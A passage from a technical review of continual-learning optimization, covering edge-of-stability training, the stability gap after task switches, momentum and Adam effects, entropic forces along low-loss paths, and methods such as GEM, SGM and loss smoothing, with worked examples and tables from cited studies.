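Cai and colleagues therefore tested stability by simulation. They trained GPT-style models with 43 million to 787 million weights, mostly with AdamW, and examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and ran the optimizer on it at several learning rates, using the same batches each time. They counted a checkpoint as being at the edge of stability if the simulated weights stayed bounded at learning rates slightly below the one used in training but grew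 without bound at rates slightly above it.

The quadratic simulation first needed a correction for slight negative curvature, which makes it diverge at any learning rate even though real training stays stable. With the curvature rescaled for AdamW, the most negative eigenvalue after warm-up was less than a tenth as large in magnitude as the largest positive one.

Training was often, but not always, at the edge. In one set of runs with the smallest model, it was at the edge for much of the run with batches of 512 and 1,024, but not after the early phase with batches of 256. Training also left the edge when the learning rate decayed. It sometimes returned after a moderate drop, but after a large enough drop it stayed stable for the rest of the run.

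Despite self-stabilization, the model finished with a higher loss when the peak learning rate was 0.04. At that setting, the rate in use was about ten times the estimated limit.

### How new data could make a stable step unstable

New examples change the gradient and the curvature together, which could make a previously stable step size unstable. In the earlier example, with L_old = 50x² and L_new = ½(10x + y)², the sharpness of the old loss is 100, so a step size of 0.015 is stable before the switch. Adding the new loss raises the sharpness to about 200.5, which lowers the largest stable step size from 0.02 to just under 0.01.

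Starting from (0, 1), a step size of 0.015 raises the old loss from 0 to 1.1 after one step and to about 10 after three, both above the gradient-flow limit of 0.5. A step size of 0.005 is stable on the combined loss and raises the old loss only to 0.125, about as much as gradient flow does. The unstable run never recovers on this quadratic, but in a real network, self-stabilization could make a similar rise temporary.

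The example adds the two losses. If the combined loss is instead an average over examples, it cannot be sharper than the sharper of the two, so the switch causes instability only if the loss on the new examples curves more than the loss on the old ones. This is plausible if the network has memorized the old examples. With two classes, the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The curvature in weight space also depends on how strongly the weights affect the score, so this calculation alone does not show that the loss on the new examples is sharper.

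This explanation is still a hypothesis. The closest measurement comes from Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, who tracked the curvature of the task 1 loss for 50 updates after a task switch on MNIST. The curvature rose with every optimizer they tried, but they reported it as a ratio to its value before the switch, so we cannot compare it with 2/η. They also measured the curvature of the task 1 loss on test images, rather than that of the combined training loss. The curvature may have risen because the weights left the old solution, rather than causing them to leave.

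Kamath and colleagues found that updates improved accuracy on the batches they were computed on, which is some evidence against a simple overshoot. A better test would measure batch sharpness on the combined data just before the first new update and after each of the next few, then repeat the switch at several learning rates.

### Momentum and Adam at the switch

Momentum can cause overshoot even when the sharpness is well below the stability limit. For m ← βm + g, that limit on a quadratic is 2(1 + β)/η, so a momentum of 0.9 nearly doubles the maximum stable sharpness at a given learning rate. But if the gradient keeps the same direction, the same momentum makes the steps grow to ten times their original length, and they shrink only gradually when the gradient reverses.

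In the two-weight example above, a learning rate of 0.0005 with momentum 0.9 gives the same long-run speed as plain steps of 0.005. However, the old loss rises to about 0.32 instead of 0.125, even though the sharpness is far below the limit of 7,600. The momentum was zero at the switch, so the overshoot comes entirely from momentum that builds up afterwards, and clearing it at the switch would make no difference.

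Adam can take overly large steps when gradients suddenly grow, because it divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. If the gradients on the old data have become tiny, the average is tiny too, and it grows only gradually when large gradients arrive. With decay rates of 0.9 for the gradient and 0.99 for its square, a sudden steady gradient produces steps that peak at about 2.1 times the learning rate before settling back to the learning rate. *STABLE* (2026) similarly argues that carrying the optimizer's state over to a new task scales the updates to suit the old task and causes an abrupt departure from the old solution.

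In their joint-training experiments, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimizer, measured task 1 accuracy after every update, and repeated each experiment five times. In a second set of runs, they cleared the stored state of momentum SGD and Adam at every switch. The table gives the average largest drop, as a percentage of the accuracy just before each switch.

| Benchmark | Plain SGD | Momentum | Momentum, cleared | Adam | Adam, cleared |
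|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, new digits | 3.4 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10, new classes | 24.1 | 42.5 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 19.3 |
| Mini-ImageNet, new classes | 33.2 | 40.9 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 56.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 5.3 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100, same categories | 24.3 | 23.2 | 21.4 | 25.6 | 29.5 |

Networks trained with plain SGD, which stores nothing between steps, still lost about a quarter of their accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a gap can arise without stored state. However, stored state can make the gap much larger. When training on MNIST first switched from two digits to four, networks trained with Adam lost 88% of their accuracy on the original digits, compared with 10% for plain SGD.

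Clearing the momentum had almost no effect on MNIST, as we would expect if the old gradients had already faded and the harmful momentum built up after the switch. On CIFAR-10, clearing it almost halved the drop, to the level of plain SGD, so momentum left over from the old task probably mattered there.

Clearing Adam's state helped on three benchmarks but made the average drop larger on the other two, possibly because Adam's first update after a reset moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Results for Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100 varied by several percentage points between runs, so small differences on those two benchmarks mean little.

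The new-class benchmarks give the fairest comparison of plain SGD with momentum, because the tuned learning rates there, 0.1 for plain SGD and 0.01 with momentum, produce the same speed under a steady gradient. On rotated MNIST, both used 0.1, so the momentum runs could move ten times as fast, and the larger drop may be due more to step size than to momentum itself.

Pusch and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agents had gaps whether or not Adam's state was carried over, which also suggests that stale state is only part of the cause.

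### Gain modulation

Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues also proposed an optimizer inspired by noradrenaline, a brain chemical that makes neurons respond more strongly in uncertain situations. The optimizer multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by a gain g, which rises when the network's predictions are uncertain and then decays towards 1. Its average drop was 1.7% on MNIST with new digits, 13.4% on CIFAR-10 and 30.0% on Mini-ImageNet, all lower than with the other optimizers. On rotated MNIST it was 5.4%, about the same as with plain SGD.

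One of their control experiments tested the effect of step size. Because the network uses the weights W = gw, a gradient step on w changes W by g² times the usual amount. The control did not rescale the weights but multiplied the learning rate by g². The network learned new tasks well, but its average gap was the largest of all the variants. Longer steps immediately after a task switch can therefore make the drop worse.

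The smaller gap with gain modulation is harder to explain. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues attribute it to flattening, because the curvature measured in W is 1/g² times the curvature measured in w. But the step in W is also g² times as long, so the product of step size and curvature, which determines stability, is the same in both sets of coordinates. The relevant difference from the control must be that changing the gain rescales the weights directly. In their MNIST networks, which have no biases, a shared gain on every layer leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged but makes the network more confident, which changes the gradients.

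On the harder image datasets, the gain acted only on the output layer, and momentum SGD trained the rest of the network. Those results therefore do not isolate the optimizer's effect, but they suggest that the output layer plays a large part in the drop.

### The output layer

Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, asked how much of the drop comes from the output layer and how much from the features below it. They trained ResNet-18s on sequences of new classes with a small memory of old images. They tested each network with its trained linear output layer and again with that layer replaced by a nearest-mean classifier, which averages the features of each class and assigns an image to the class with the closest average.

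To find the best performance the features could support, they computed these averages from all the training images seen so far. The table shows the largest drop as a percentage of the accuracy before the switch.

| Benchmark | Linear output layer | Nearest-mean classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 54.0 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.0 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 61.6 | 28.8 |
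| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | 49.2 | 12.1 |

Replacing the output layer removed about half to three quarters of the drop. The features evidently still contained much of the information about old classes, but the original output layer failed to use it.

The class averages are recalculated from the current features at every test, so this classifier adapts immediately when the features move. A fixed linear layer could fail after such a movement even if its weights had not changed, so changes to the output layer may not have caused the same share of the drop. Łapacz and colleagues tested only once per epoch, so they could have missed a shorter and deeper drop.

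Their networks gained new output units for every task and could not train on all the old images. Kamath and colleagues added no new classes, so untrained output units cannot explain the drop they found, though existing output weights may still have changed too quickly. Repeating the nearest-mean test in their setting without new classes would help separate the effects of the output layer from those of the features.

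### Unfamiliar examples beside memorized ones

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. This is 0.001 for a memorized image with p = 0.999 and 0.9 for an unfamiliar image with p = 0.1. Even in a batch with equal numbers of both, an unfamiliar image's gradient at the scores can be 900 times as large as a memorized image's. The ratio may be different for the weight gradients, because the two images also produce different internal activations.

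This imbalance can arise even when the classes stay the same, so it fits the experiment with two random halves of CIFAR-10 better than an explanation based on new output units. With finite steps, a larger gradient moves the weights further before the next gradient can correct the direction. A large gradient alone does not make descent unstable, because stability on a quadratic depends on the curvature and the step size.

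The gradual weighting in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* reduces the curvature from the new examples by the same factor as their gradients, so the results are consistent with either a gradient imbalance or a step that is too long for the new curvature. Keeping the new examples at full weight and shortening the steps would help tell these explanations apart.

### Loss spikes and re-warming in language models

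A language model's loss can also rise temporarily when training moves to new data. None of the studies below measured the loss on a straight path from the start of the new phase to its end, so the comparison with the image experiments is only suggestive.

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text and fine-tuned them on mathematics, code or instructions. The training loss jumped during the first few steps of fine-tuning and later fell below its starting value. Higher learning rates produced larger spikes but led to a lower final loss.

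Competition between old and new data cannot explain a spike in the loss that the optimizer is minimizing. Batch noise is also an unlikely cause in Kotha and Liang's main setup, because each batch contained about 4.2 million tokens, roughly the size of the entire fine-tuning dataset. Step size and the behaviour of Adam are therefore more likely causes. Kotha and Liang cleared the optimizer's state before fine-tuning, so averages left over from pretraining cannot be responsible. Mixing in web text made the spike slightly smaller. They did not establish whether the spike itself harms the final model.

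A slower rise in the loss on old data may have another cause. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, continued pretraining models with up to 1.7 billion weights, excluding embeddings, on a new body of text. They describe three patterns in the old-data loss:

- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then partly recovers.
- It rises and then falls below its starting value.

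They model the loss as the value it would have reached with continued training on the old data, plus a term for the change of data:

B(1 − (1 + ES)^(−b))

Here S is the sum of the learning rates since the switch, and B, E and b are fitted constants. At first this term grows quickly, which raises the loss on old data. Later it levels off near B, and the general improvement from further training can outweigh it. A higher learning rate makes S grow faster, so the loss rises sooner, but B stays the same.

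This formula fits the measured curves without any term for instability or optimizer state. The slow rise can therefore come from ordinary adaptation to new text, unlike the brief spikes that Kotha and Liang saw in the loss being minimized. Mixing in some old data made the shift smaller. But in the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained only on new text, so the training objective did not directly penalize a rise in the old loss.

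Learning-rate schedules complicate both comparisons. Pretraining usually ends at a low learning rate, and the next phase often raises it again (re-warming). A rise in loss could then come from the higher rate as well as from the new data.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* that raising the learning rate too quickly can cause loss spikes even when the data does not change. When they trained models with 93 million and 170 million weights from scratch and shortened the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled near the end of the warm-up, and higher peak rates gave higher spikes. The sharpness was very high at this stage and fell soon afterwards. Within a range of peak rates, the best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak rate.

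Results from Cai and colleagues suggest how the same thing could happen during re-warming. When the learning rate η falls, the stability limit 2/η rises and the sharpness can grow. In some of their runs, the sharpness rose back to the limit at the lower rate, so returning to the original rate at that point would have put it above the limit for that rate. Whether this explains spikes after a change of data is untested. A simple control would be to re-warm one copy of the model on its old data and another on the new data, with the same schedule and optimizer state, and compare the first few hundred steps.

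## How gradient noise keeps SGD off a flat path

A step that is too large for the curvature can push SGD off a low-loss path. Batch noise can also push it off, even when every step is stable and the loss is constant along the path, if the valley around the path is narrower in some places than in others.

### Bouncing above the valley floor

In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers using SGD without momentum and measured the full training loss at ten points on the line between the weights before and after each update. For most of training, the loss along these lines fell and then rose, as if each step carried the weights from one wall of a valley to the other. The researchers called the lowest point on each line the valley floor.

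By their definition, a step crosses a barrier if some point between the old and new weights has a higher loss than both. Steps almost never crossed a barrier. The table gives their results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, where the height is the average loss at the two ends of a step minus the lowest loss between them.

| Epoch | Barriers crossed in 450 steps | Average height, learning rate 0.1 | Average height, learning rate 0.05 |
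|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0199 | 0.0050 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.0104 | 0.0035 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.0025 | 0.0011 |

The few barriers late in training were much lower than the training loss at that point. With full-batch gradients, the valley floor fell steadily from step to step, but under SGD it went up and down. Xing and colleagues concluded that a large learning rate keeps the weights high enough to pass over these bumps. But runs with small learning rates did not cross barriers either, and the researchers suggest that SGD probably finds other directions to continue in.

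These results need not conflict with the large temporary drops after new data arrive, because the experiments interpolate between different points. Xing and colleagues used a fixed dataset and interpolated between the weights before and after each update, to check whether a single step had crossed a peak in the loss. The experiment that added the second half of CIFAR-10 interpolated between the first and last weights of a whole training phase, and compared the networks along that line with the ones SGD passed through during the phase.

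A trajectory can therefore reach high loss without crossing a barrier in the 2018 sense. The quadratic loss in the earlier example is convex, so it has no such barriers, but steps that were too long made it grow without limit.

### A push without a slope

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain the effect of noise with a loss of two weights:

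V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

The valley floor is the line x = 0, where the loss is 0 for every y. The positive function g(y) is the curvature across the valley, so the valley is narrow where g is large. Without noise, weights on the floor never move.

Now add white noise, which is random, independent from moment to moment and equally strong in both directions. Its strength is the temperature T, defined so that in a short time dt the noise adds a random displacement with variance 2T dt to each weight. For SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The weights then follow

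dx/dt = −g(y)x + noise

dy/dt = −½g′(y)x² + noise

Suppose x settles much faster than y moves. We can then average over x in three steps:

1. At a fixed y, the slope pulls x back to the floor while the noise drives it away. The average of x² changes at the rate −2g⟨x²⟩ + 2T, so it settles at T/g.
2. Putting this average into the second equation gives a drift along the valley of −½g′ · T/g, or −(T/2)g′/g.
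3. This is the drift that a slope of the effective potential (T/2) ln g would produce.

The drift always points towards lower curvature. Physicists call this an entropic force because it comes from the room available for random motion rather than from a difference in energy.

Over a long time, the probability density of y becomes proportional to exp(−(T/2) ln g / T) = 1/√g. If the curvature g is nine times as high at one point as at another, the weights are a third as likely to be near the first point. The loss on the valley floor is 0 at both points, and the average loss of the bouncing weights is also the same at both, ½g · T/g = T/2, because the bounces are smaller where the valley is steeper.

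Di Carlo and colleagues give the effective potential as T ln g, which would make the density nine times lower instead of three. The potential they start from gives ½T ln g, because the derivative of ½g(y)x² with respect to y keeps the factor ½. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (Liu and Hu, 2025) also arrives at ½T ln g, by integrating the joint density of x and y, proportional to exp(−V/T), over x. The missing ½ changes the strength of the force but not its direction.

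A threefold difference in density does little to keep SGD off a path, but a network has many steep directions and their effects multiply. If the curvature rises ninefold in each of ten independent directions, the density falls by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If it rises by only 20% in each of 100 independent directions, the density falls by a factor of about 9,000.

The two-weight network with loss (uv − 1)² has an entropic force too. The curvature across its zero-loss hyperbola is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, 0.5), so white noise pushes the weights towards (1, 1). Rescaling a network's layers can change the curvature without changing the network's outputs, so curvature is a doubtful guide to how well a network generalizes. Di Carlo and colleagues point out that SGD still responds to the curvature of the loss at the actual weights.

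If the valley floor also slopes, the loss becomes c(y) + ½g(y)x² and the total drift is −c′ − (T/2)g′/g. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it entropic trapping when the second term cancels or outweighs the first, so that the weights stop moving down the valley or move back up it. With c′ = −0.01 and g′/g = 1, the drift is zero at T = 0.02 and reverses at higher T.

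Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive a general version for networks with any number of weights. The average weights m of many SGD runs approximately descend

L(m) + ½Tr(CH)

where C is the covariance of the weights across runs, H is the Hessian at m, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The gradient has to treat C as fixed. In the valley example, ½Tr(CH) equals T/2 everywhere, so differentiating after substituting C = T/g would wrongly give no force at all. With C fixed, the result is again −(T/2)g′/g. On a linear network and a nonlinear one trained on a two-class version of MNIST, these equations predicted the average weights better than gradient flow did. They failed where the spread of the weights was far from Gaussian.

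### Curvature along low-loss paths

This force matters between real solutions only if the curvature rises along the path that joins them. Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and used AutoNEB to join pairs of them by curved low-loss paths. The loss fell a little near each end and stayed nearly constant in between, often below its value at the endpoints, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends.

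They measured the curvature using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, an estimate of the sum of all its eigenvalues, and the leading part of its spectrum on 1,024 training images. All three showed the rise. The last two rely on an approximation that holds only near a minimum, but the first does not. The measured eigenvalues rose together, so this resembles the case of many steep directions. The curvature also kept rising where the loss had levelled off, which suggests that the rise was not just a side effect of lower loss.

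To measure the force itself, they started networks at points along one of these paths and trained them with a modified form of SGD:

1. Take 15 ordinary SGD steps.
2. Move the weights to the nearest point on the path.
3. Repeat.

Without the second step, SGD drifts off the path in other directions, which makes its progress along the path hard to follow. But projecting after every step would remove the force. In the valley example, the slope along y is ½g′x², which is zero on the floor. One noisy step moves x away from zero, but the projection returns it to zero before SGD computes the next gradient. SGD needs several steps between projections for the weights to spread up the walls, where the slope along the valley is no longer zero.

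Using fifteen steps is a compromise that probably understates the push from moderately curved directions. At the learning rate of 0.02 used in most runs, a direction with curvature 2 reaches about 70% of its full variance in fifteen steps, but one with curvature 0.1 reaches only 6%.

The networks drifted back to the nearest end of the path, and those that started farther from the ends took longer. Some drifted back even though the loss rose slightly along the way. Smaller batches and higher learning rates both sped up the return, and the effect of the learning rate remained after Di Carlo and colleagues rescaled time to account for the longer steps. This dependence on noise is the best evidence that the force is entropic, because an ordinary slope in the loss would not produce it.

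The valley model predicts a return time proportional to the batch size, but the measured time grew roughly exponentially with it. The opposing slope in the loss may partly explain this, because it cancels more of the push as the noise gets weaker.

Adam and SGD with Nesterov momentum returned faster than plain SGD. Momentum makes the effective steps longer, so this comparison does not show that these optimizers respond more strongly to curvature than plain SGD at equal step length.

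### Siblings and the curvature bump

Di Carlo and colleagues then used instability analysis to measure curvature on straight paths between siblings. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier between siblings shrank quickly as the split came later. But even after the loss had become nearly flat along the path, the sharpness still rose in the middle. They found the same pattern for ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

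They compared the two profiles by dividing each profile's highest value on the line by its lowest. This ratio was larger for the loss when the split was early and larger for the sharpness when it was late. They take this to mean that slopes in the loss determine the region the network settles in early in training, and that entropic forces become more important later.

The bump clearly persists, but the ratios do not measure the relative strength of the two forces. A rise in loss from 0.001 to 0.002 gives the same ratio as a rise from 1 to 2, and the effect of either depends on the temperature. Di Carlo and colleagues also did not run the projected version of SGD on these straight paths, so the entropic force there is inferred from the sharpness.

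AutoNEB lowers the loss along a path by adjusting the points between its endpoints, and this could favour sharp regions. Straight-line interpolation makes no such adjustment, yet the bump in sharpness appears on both kinds of path, which suggests that the adjustment alone doesn't explain it. Many other low-loss paths may still exist between the same solutions, and some could avoid the sharp region.

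### Noise in real training

*A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) found that near a minimum, the covariance of the batch gradients is close to H/B, the Hessian divided by the batch size. On a small network trained on MNIST, the correlation between the two was as high as 0.999. SGD's gradient noise is therefore strongest in the steep directions and almost absent in the flat ones, so white noise, which is equally strong in every direction, is a poor model of it.

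With this noise, the variance of x in the valley example is η/(2B) at any curvature. The drift is then −ηg′/(4B), and the effective potential is ηg/(4B) instead of a logarithm. Since there is hardly any noise along the floor, little random motion opposes the drift, so the weights may be confined more tightly than the factor of three suggests.

Xie and colleagues used the same noise model to estimate how long SGD takes to escape from a minimum over a real loss barrier of height ΔL. If the curvature along the escape direction has the same size H at the minimum and at the top of the barrier, the time is proportional to

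(1/H) exp(2BΔL/(ηH))

With B = 64, η = 0.1 and ΔL = 0.01, the exponential factor in the escape time is about 3.6 when H is 10 and about 360,000 when H is 1. SGD leaves sharp minima much sooner than flat ones, so it spends more time in flat ones. With white noise, escape time still depends exponentially on barrier height but depends on curvature only through a square root, so the preference for flat minima is much weaker.

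*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) argues that the noise grows more than proportionally with curvature. That would fit the finding in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) that the weights vary more in sharper directions. The white-noise model predicts the opposite, with a variance of T/g. In the valley example the drift is −½g′⟨x²⟩, so it points towards lower curvature in all these cases and differs only in strength.

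When a valley has several steep directions, however, SGD can move towards higher total curvature. Suppose that moving along the valley lowers the curvature by 1 in a direction where the weights have variance 0.04, and raises it by 10 in a direction where they have variance 0.001. The first change contributes ½ × 0.04 to the drift and the second contributes −½ × 0.01, so the weights move forward even though the total curvature rises by 9.

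The idea that SGD favors flat regions is a useful approximation, but it doesn't always hold. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyzes deep linear networks trained with noisy labels. It describes SGD as minimizing the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient, so among equally good solutions, SGD favors those where the batch gradients vary least. These are the flattest solutions only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. With very uneven noise, SGD can settle at arbitrarily sharp solutions. The sharpening stopped when the researchers switched to full-batch gradients. They also found that uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in MLPs, recurrent networks and transformers.

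Nearly all the direct evidence for entropic forces on low-loss paths comes from small image classifiers, and the projected runs used a single path. Liu and colleagues looked for the force indirectly in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. If the force were negligible, runs with the same sum of learning rates and the same final rate should reach the same loss. Runs with peak rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 reached nearly the same loss, with slightly lower losses at the smaller rates. This suggests a weak entropic force against the direction of progress, at least early in training, the only part they had the resources to test.

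### Staying at one end and crossing high loss

An entropic force can explain why SGD stays near one end of a flat path, but it does not by itself explain the detour SGD takes after new data arrive. SGD then reaches the other end, so the gradient from the new data must outweigh any entropic force holding the weights in place.

The force is also too weak to raise the loss much. In the white-noise model, the drift can raise the loss on the valley floor by at most the amount it lowers (T/2) ln g, summed over the steep directions. Bouncing adds T/2 to the loss per steep direction, so if the curvature fell ninefold in all of them, the floor could rise by at most ln 9, or about 2.2, times the loss from bouncing. Liu and colleagues estimated that bouncing adds 110 times the learning rate to GPT-2's loss. At a rate of 0.0006, that is 0.066, which puts the limit at about 0.15. This limit is rough and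 does not carry over to image classifiers, but it suggests that the drift would raise the loss only slightly.

Noise could still contribute to the detour by pushing SGD away from the sharp middle of a straight path, after which the new gradient or a step that is too long takes it through high loss. The noise level makes this plausible in the experiment with two halves of CIFAR-10. If we count momentum of 0.9 as a tenfold longer step, the ratio of learning rate to batch size there was about 0.0016, close to the 0.00125 in most of the projected runs. By the same measure, the ratio was about 0.000006 at the end of the training that produced the Wide ResNets, so the noise would have pushed SGD much more weakly there.

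Testing this would require measuring the curvature along the straight path between the start and end of the second training phase, and repeating that phase with much larger batches at the same learning rate. If the drop stayed the same, batch noise would not be its main cause. If it shrank, noise would be part of the cause, though not necessarily through an entropic force, because larger batches also reduce the random error in each step. The learning rate would also have to be low enough for stability, because self-stabilization pushes even full-batch descent towards flatter regions.

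## Changing the optimizer to avoid the high-loss region

Each proposed cause of the detour suggests a change that should prevent it. If the gradient from the new data overwhelms the gradient from the old data, it should help to remove the conflicting part of the update or introduce the new data gradually. If the steps are too long, it should help to limit how far the weights move. Clearing the optimizer's state and modulating neurons' gains, both described earlier, reduced the drop on some benchmarks but not all.

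To judge such a method, we need to know its lowest accuracy on old data during training as well as its final accuracy, because it can produce a better final network even if training still passes through a high-loss region.

### Projecting out conflicting gradients

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017, tries to learn a new task without raising the loss on old ones. A simpler version, A-GEM, computes the gradient g for the next update and a gradient g_old on a batch of stored old examples. If g · g_old is zero or positive, A-GEM leaves g unchanged. If it is negative, a short step against g would raise the old loss, so A-GEM replaces g with

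g − (g·g_old / g_old·g_old) g_old

This is the vector closest to g among those at right angles to g_old, so a very short step against it leaves the old loss unchanged. GEM itself computes a separate gradient for each old task and finds an update that doesn't conflict with any of them.

In their original form, both methods minimize only the loss on the new task and use the stored examples as a constraint. GEM had larger stability gaps than ordinary replay, and Hess and colleagues suspected that this choice of loss was the reason. They therefore applied the projection to the joint loss. On the nth task, the gradient before projection was

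g = (1/n) g_new + (1 − 1/n) g_old

They registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiments. They expected projection to reduce the stability gap, and a smaller gap to speed up learning and improve the final network. The table compares projection with the joint-training results given earlier. Each cell gives the average lowest accuracy, then the final accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Joint training | With A-GEM's projection | With GEM's projection |
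|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 86.7 / 97.5 | 86.6 / 97.5 | 87.5 / 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100, same categories | 42.9 / 52.4 | 42.7 / 52.0 | 42.2 / 52.6 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes | 22.5 / 32.2 | 23.1 / 32.5 | 2.8 / 16.5 |
| Mini-ImageNet, new classes | 16.5 / 28.1 | 16.4 / 28.5 | 0.0 / 3.3 |

With all the old data available, A-GEM's projection made almost no difference. GEM's projection helped slightly on rotated MNIST but ruined performance on the two benchmarks with new classes. With only a small replay memory, GEM's projection raised the final accuracy on rotated MNIST from 91.9% to 93.7% but harmed performance on the other three benchmarks. Hess and colleagues concluded that the experiments showed no clear and consistent benefit.

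This is only weak evidence against gradient conflict as a cause of the gap, because the projection often had little effect on the update. The joint gradient already includes g_old, so on the second task the projection changes the update only if g_new · g_old is below −‖g_old‖². At an exact minimum of the old loss, g_old is zero, so the projection leaves the first step unchanged.

In the earlier example with L_old = 50x² and L_new = ½(10x + y)², a step size of 0.005 raised the old loss to 0.125, all in the first step. After that, the joint gradient never conflicts with the gradient of the old loss, so the projection is never applied. With a step size of 0.0005, the first step raises the old loss only to about 0.001. The projection then keeps it from rising further, whereas without projection it would reach about 0.12.

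Projection might therefore work better with shorter steps. It also ignores curvature, so a step d at right angles to g_old can still raise the old loss by about ½dᵀH_old d, where H_old is the Hessian of the old loss. Hess and colleagues applied momentum after the projection, so each step included earlier gradients that might conflict with the current g_old.

The experiments therefore show that adding these projections to the joint loss does not reliably fix the problem, and that GEM's version can itself cause severe damage. They do not show that a low-loss path is unreachable or that changing the optimizer cannot help.

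### Limiting what the network can change

Harun and Kanan (2023), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, tested two explanations for the gap that arises with new classes, namely that new classes start with a very high loss at the output layer and that too much of the network is free to change. They taught a classifier pretrained on ImageNet 365 kinds of places in five groups of 73. All the old images remained available and made up half of each batch.

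To lower the initial loss, they set each new class's output weights to the average of that class's normalized features instead of random values. They also tried softened training targets, which disturb the predictions for other classes less. To limit how much the network changed, they froze the output weights of old classes, or trained only the output layer and small LoRA matrices added to the hidden layers. Their full method, SGM, combines all four techniques.

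They measure the stability gap as the average shortfall in accuracy on old classes throughout training, relative to a model trained on all the data at once.

| Change to ordinary replay | Average shortfall | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 67.67 |
| Output weights based on features | 0.027 | 68.73 |
| Frozen output weights for old classes | 0.026 | 67.94 |
| Softened targets | 0.022 | 68.24 |
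| LoRA | 0.018 | 69.19 |
| All four (SGM) | 0.006 | 70.30 |

The model trained on everything at once reached 70.69%. Harun and Kanan conclude that the results support both explanations, but the evidence for high initial loss as an explanation is mixed. Setting the output weights from features lowered that loss especially well but barely changed the shortfall on old classes. It mainly helped the model learn new classes faster.

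LoRA reduced the shortfall more than any other single change. The smaller number of trainable weights cannot fully explain this, because training only the output layer reduced accuracy more than training the output layer and the LoRA matrices together. LoRA also changes the length and direction of each update, so the experiment does not separate the effect of restricting how the weights can change from the effect of taking smaller steps.

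With SGM, the network regained 99% of the fully trained model's ImageNet accuracy within 110 updates for every group of new classes. With ordinary replay, it never regained that level. The results in the table come from one order of the classes, but over six orders the average shortfall was 0.001 with SGM and 0.020 without it. SGM therefore greatly reduces the time the network spends at low accuracy. The average is a weaker measure of how deep a brief drop is, and in the main experiments Harun and Kanan tested the network only every 50 updates.

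### Introducing the new loss gradually

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, from July 2026, replaces the sudden change of loss with a gradual one:

L = (1 − α)L_source + αL_target

Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of steps. To test the stability gap, the study divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks with two classes each and adjusted the weights of individual examples. At each task switch, the weight of the new examples rose from 0 to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the normal weight for replayed examples. The weight of examples from the task just completed fell from 1 − ρ to ρ over the same period.

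The study reports the resulting smaller drop as accuracy curves, without figures for the lowest accuracy.

The two-weight example suggests why this can work even when no step is too long. If the weight of the new loss rises from 0 to 1 over 2,000 steps of size 0.005, the network learns much of the new task before the new loss reaches full strength, and the old loss peaks at about 0.013 instead of 0.125. But the network learns more slowly. After 2,000 steps, y is still about 0.05, compared with 0.007 after a sudden switch.

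Gradual weighting also makes the early updates smaller, so a learning-rate warm-up might have the same effect. The study tested this on sequences of 100 altered versions of CIFAR-10, where only accuracy on the current version counted. Warm-up worked about as well as loss smoothing when the versions had rearranged pixels, but it had little effect when they had shuffled labels. Smaller early steps therefore explain some of the benefit for new learning, but the stability-gap test did not include a warm-up control.

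Another experiment adapted an ImageNet classifier to DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other images. When training switched suddenly to DomainNet, final ImageNet accuracy was only 14.0%. Gradually removing the ImageNet loss over the first quarter of training kept it at 78.8%. But holding that loss at a constant weight for the same period kept it at 79.0%, so the network retained its accuracy because it was still training on the old data, not because the change was gradual. For schedules of equal length, the gradual change improved DomainNet accuracy by only 0.04 to 0.25 percentage points.

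### Limiting the distance moved

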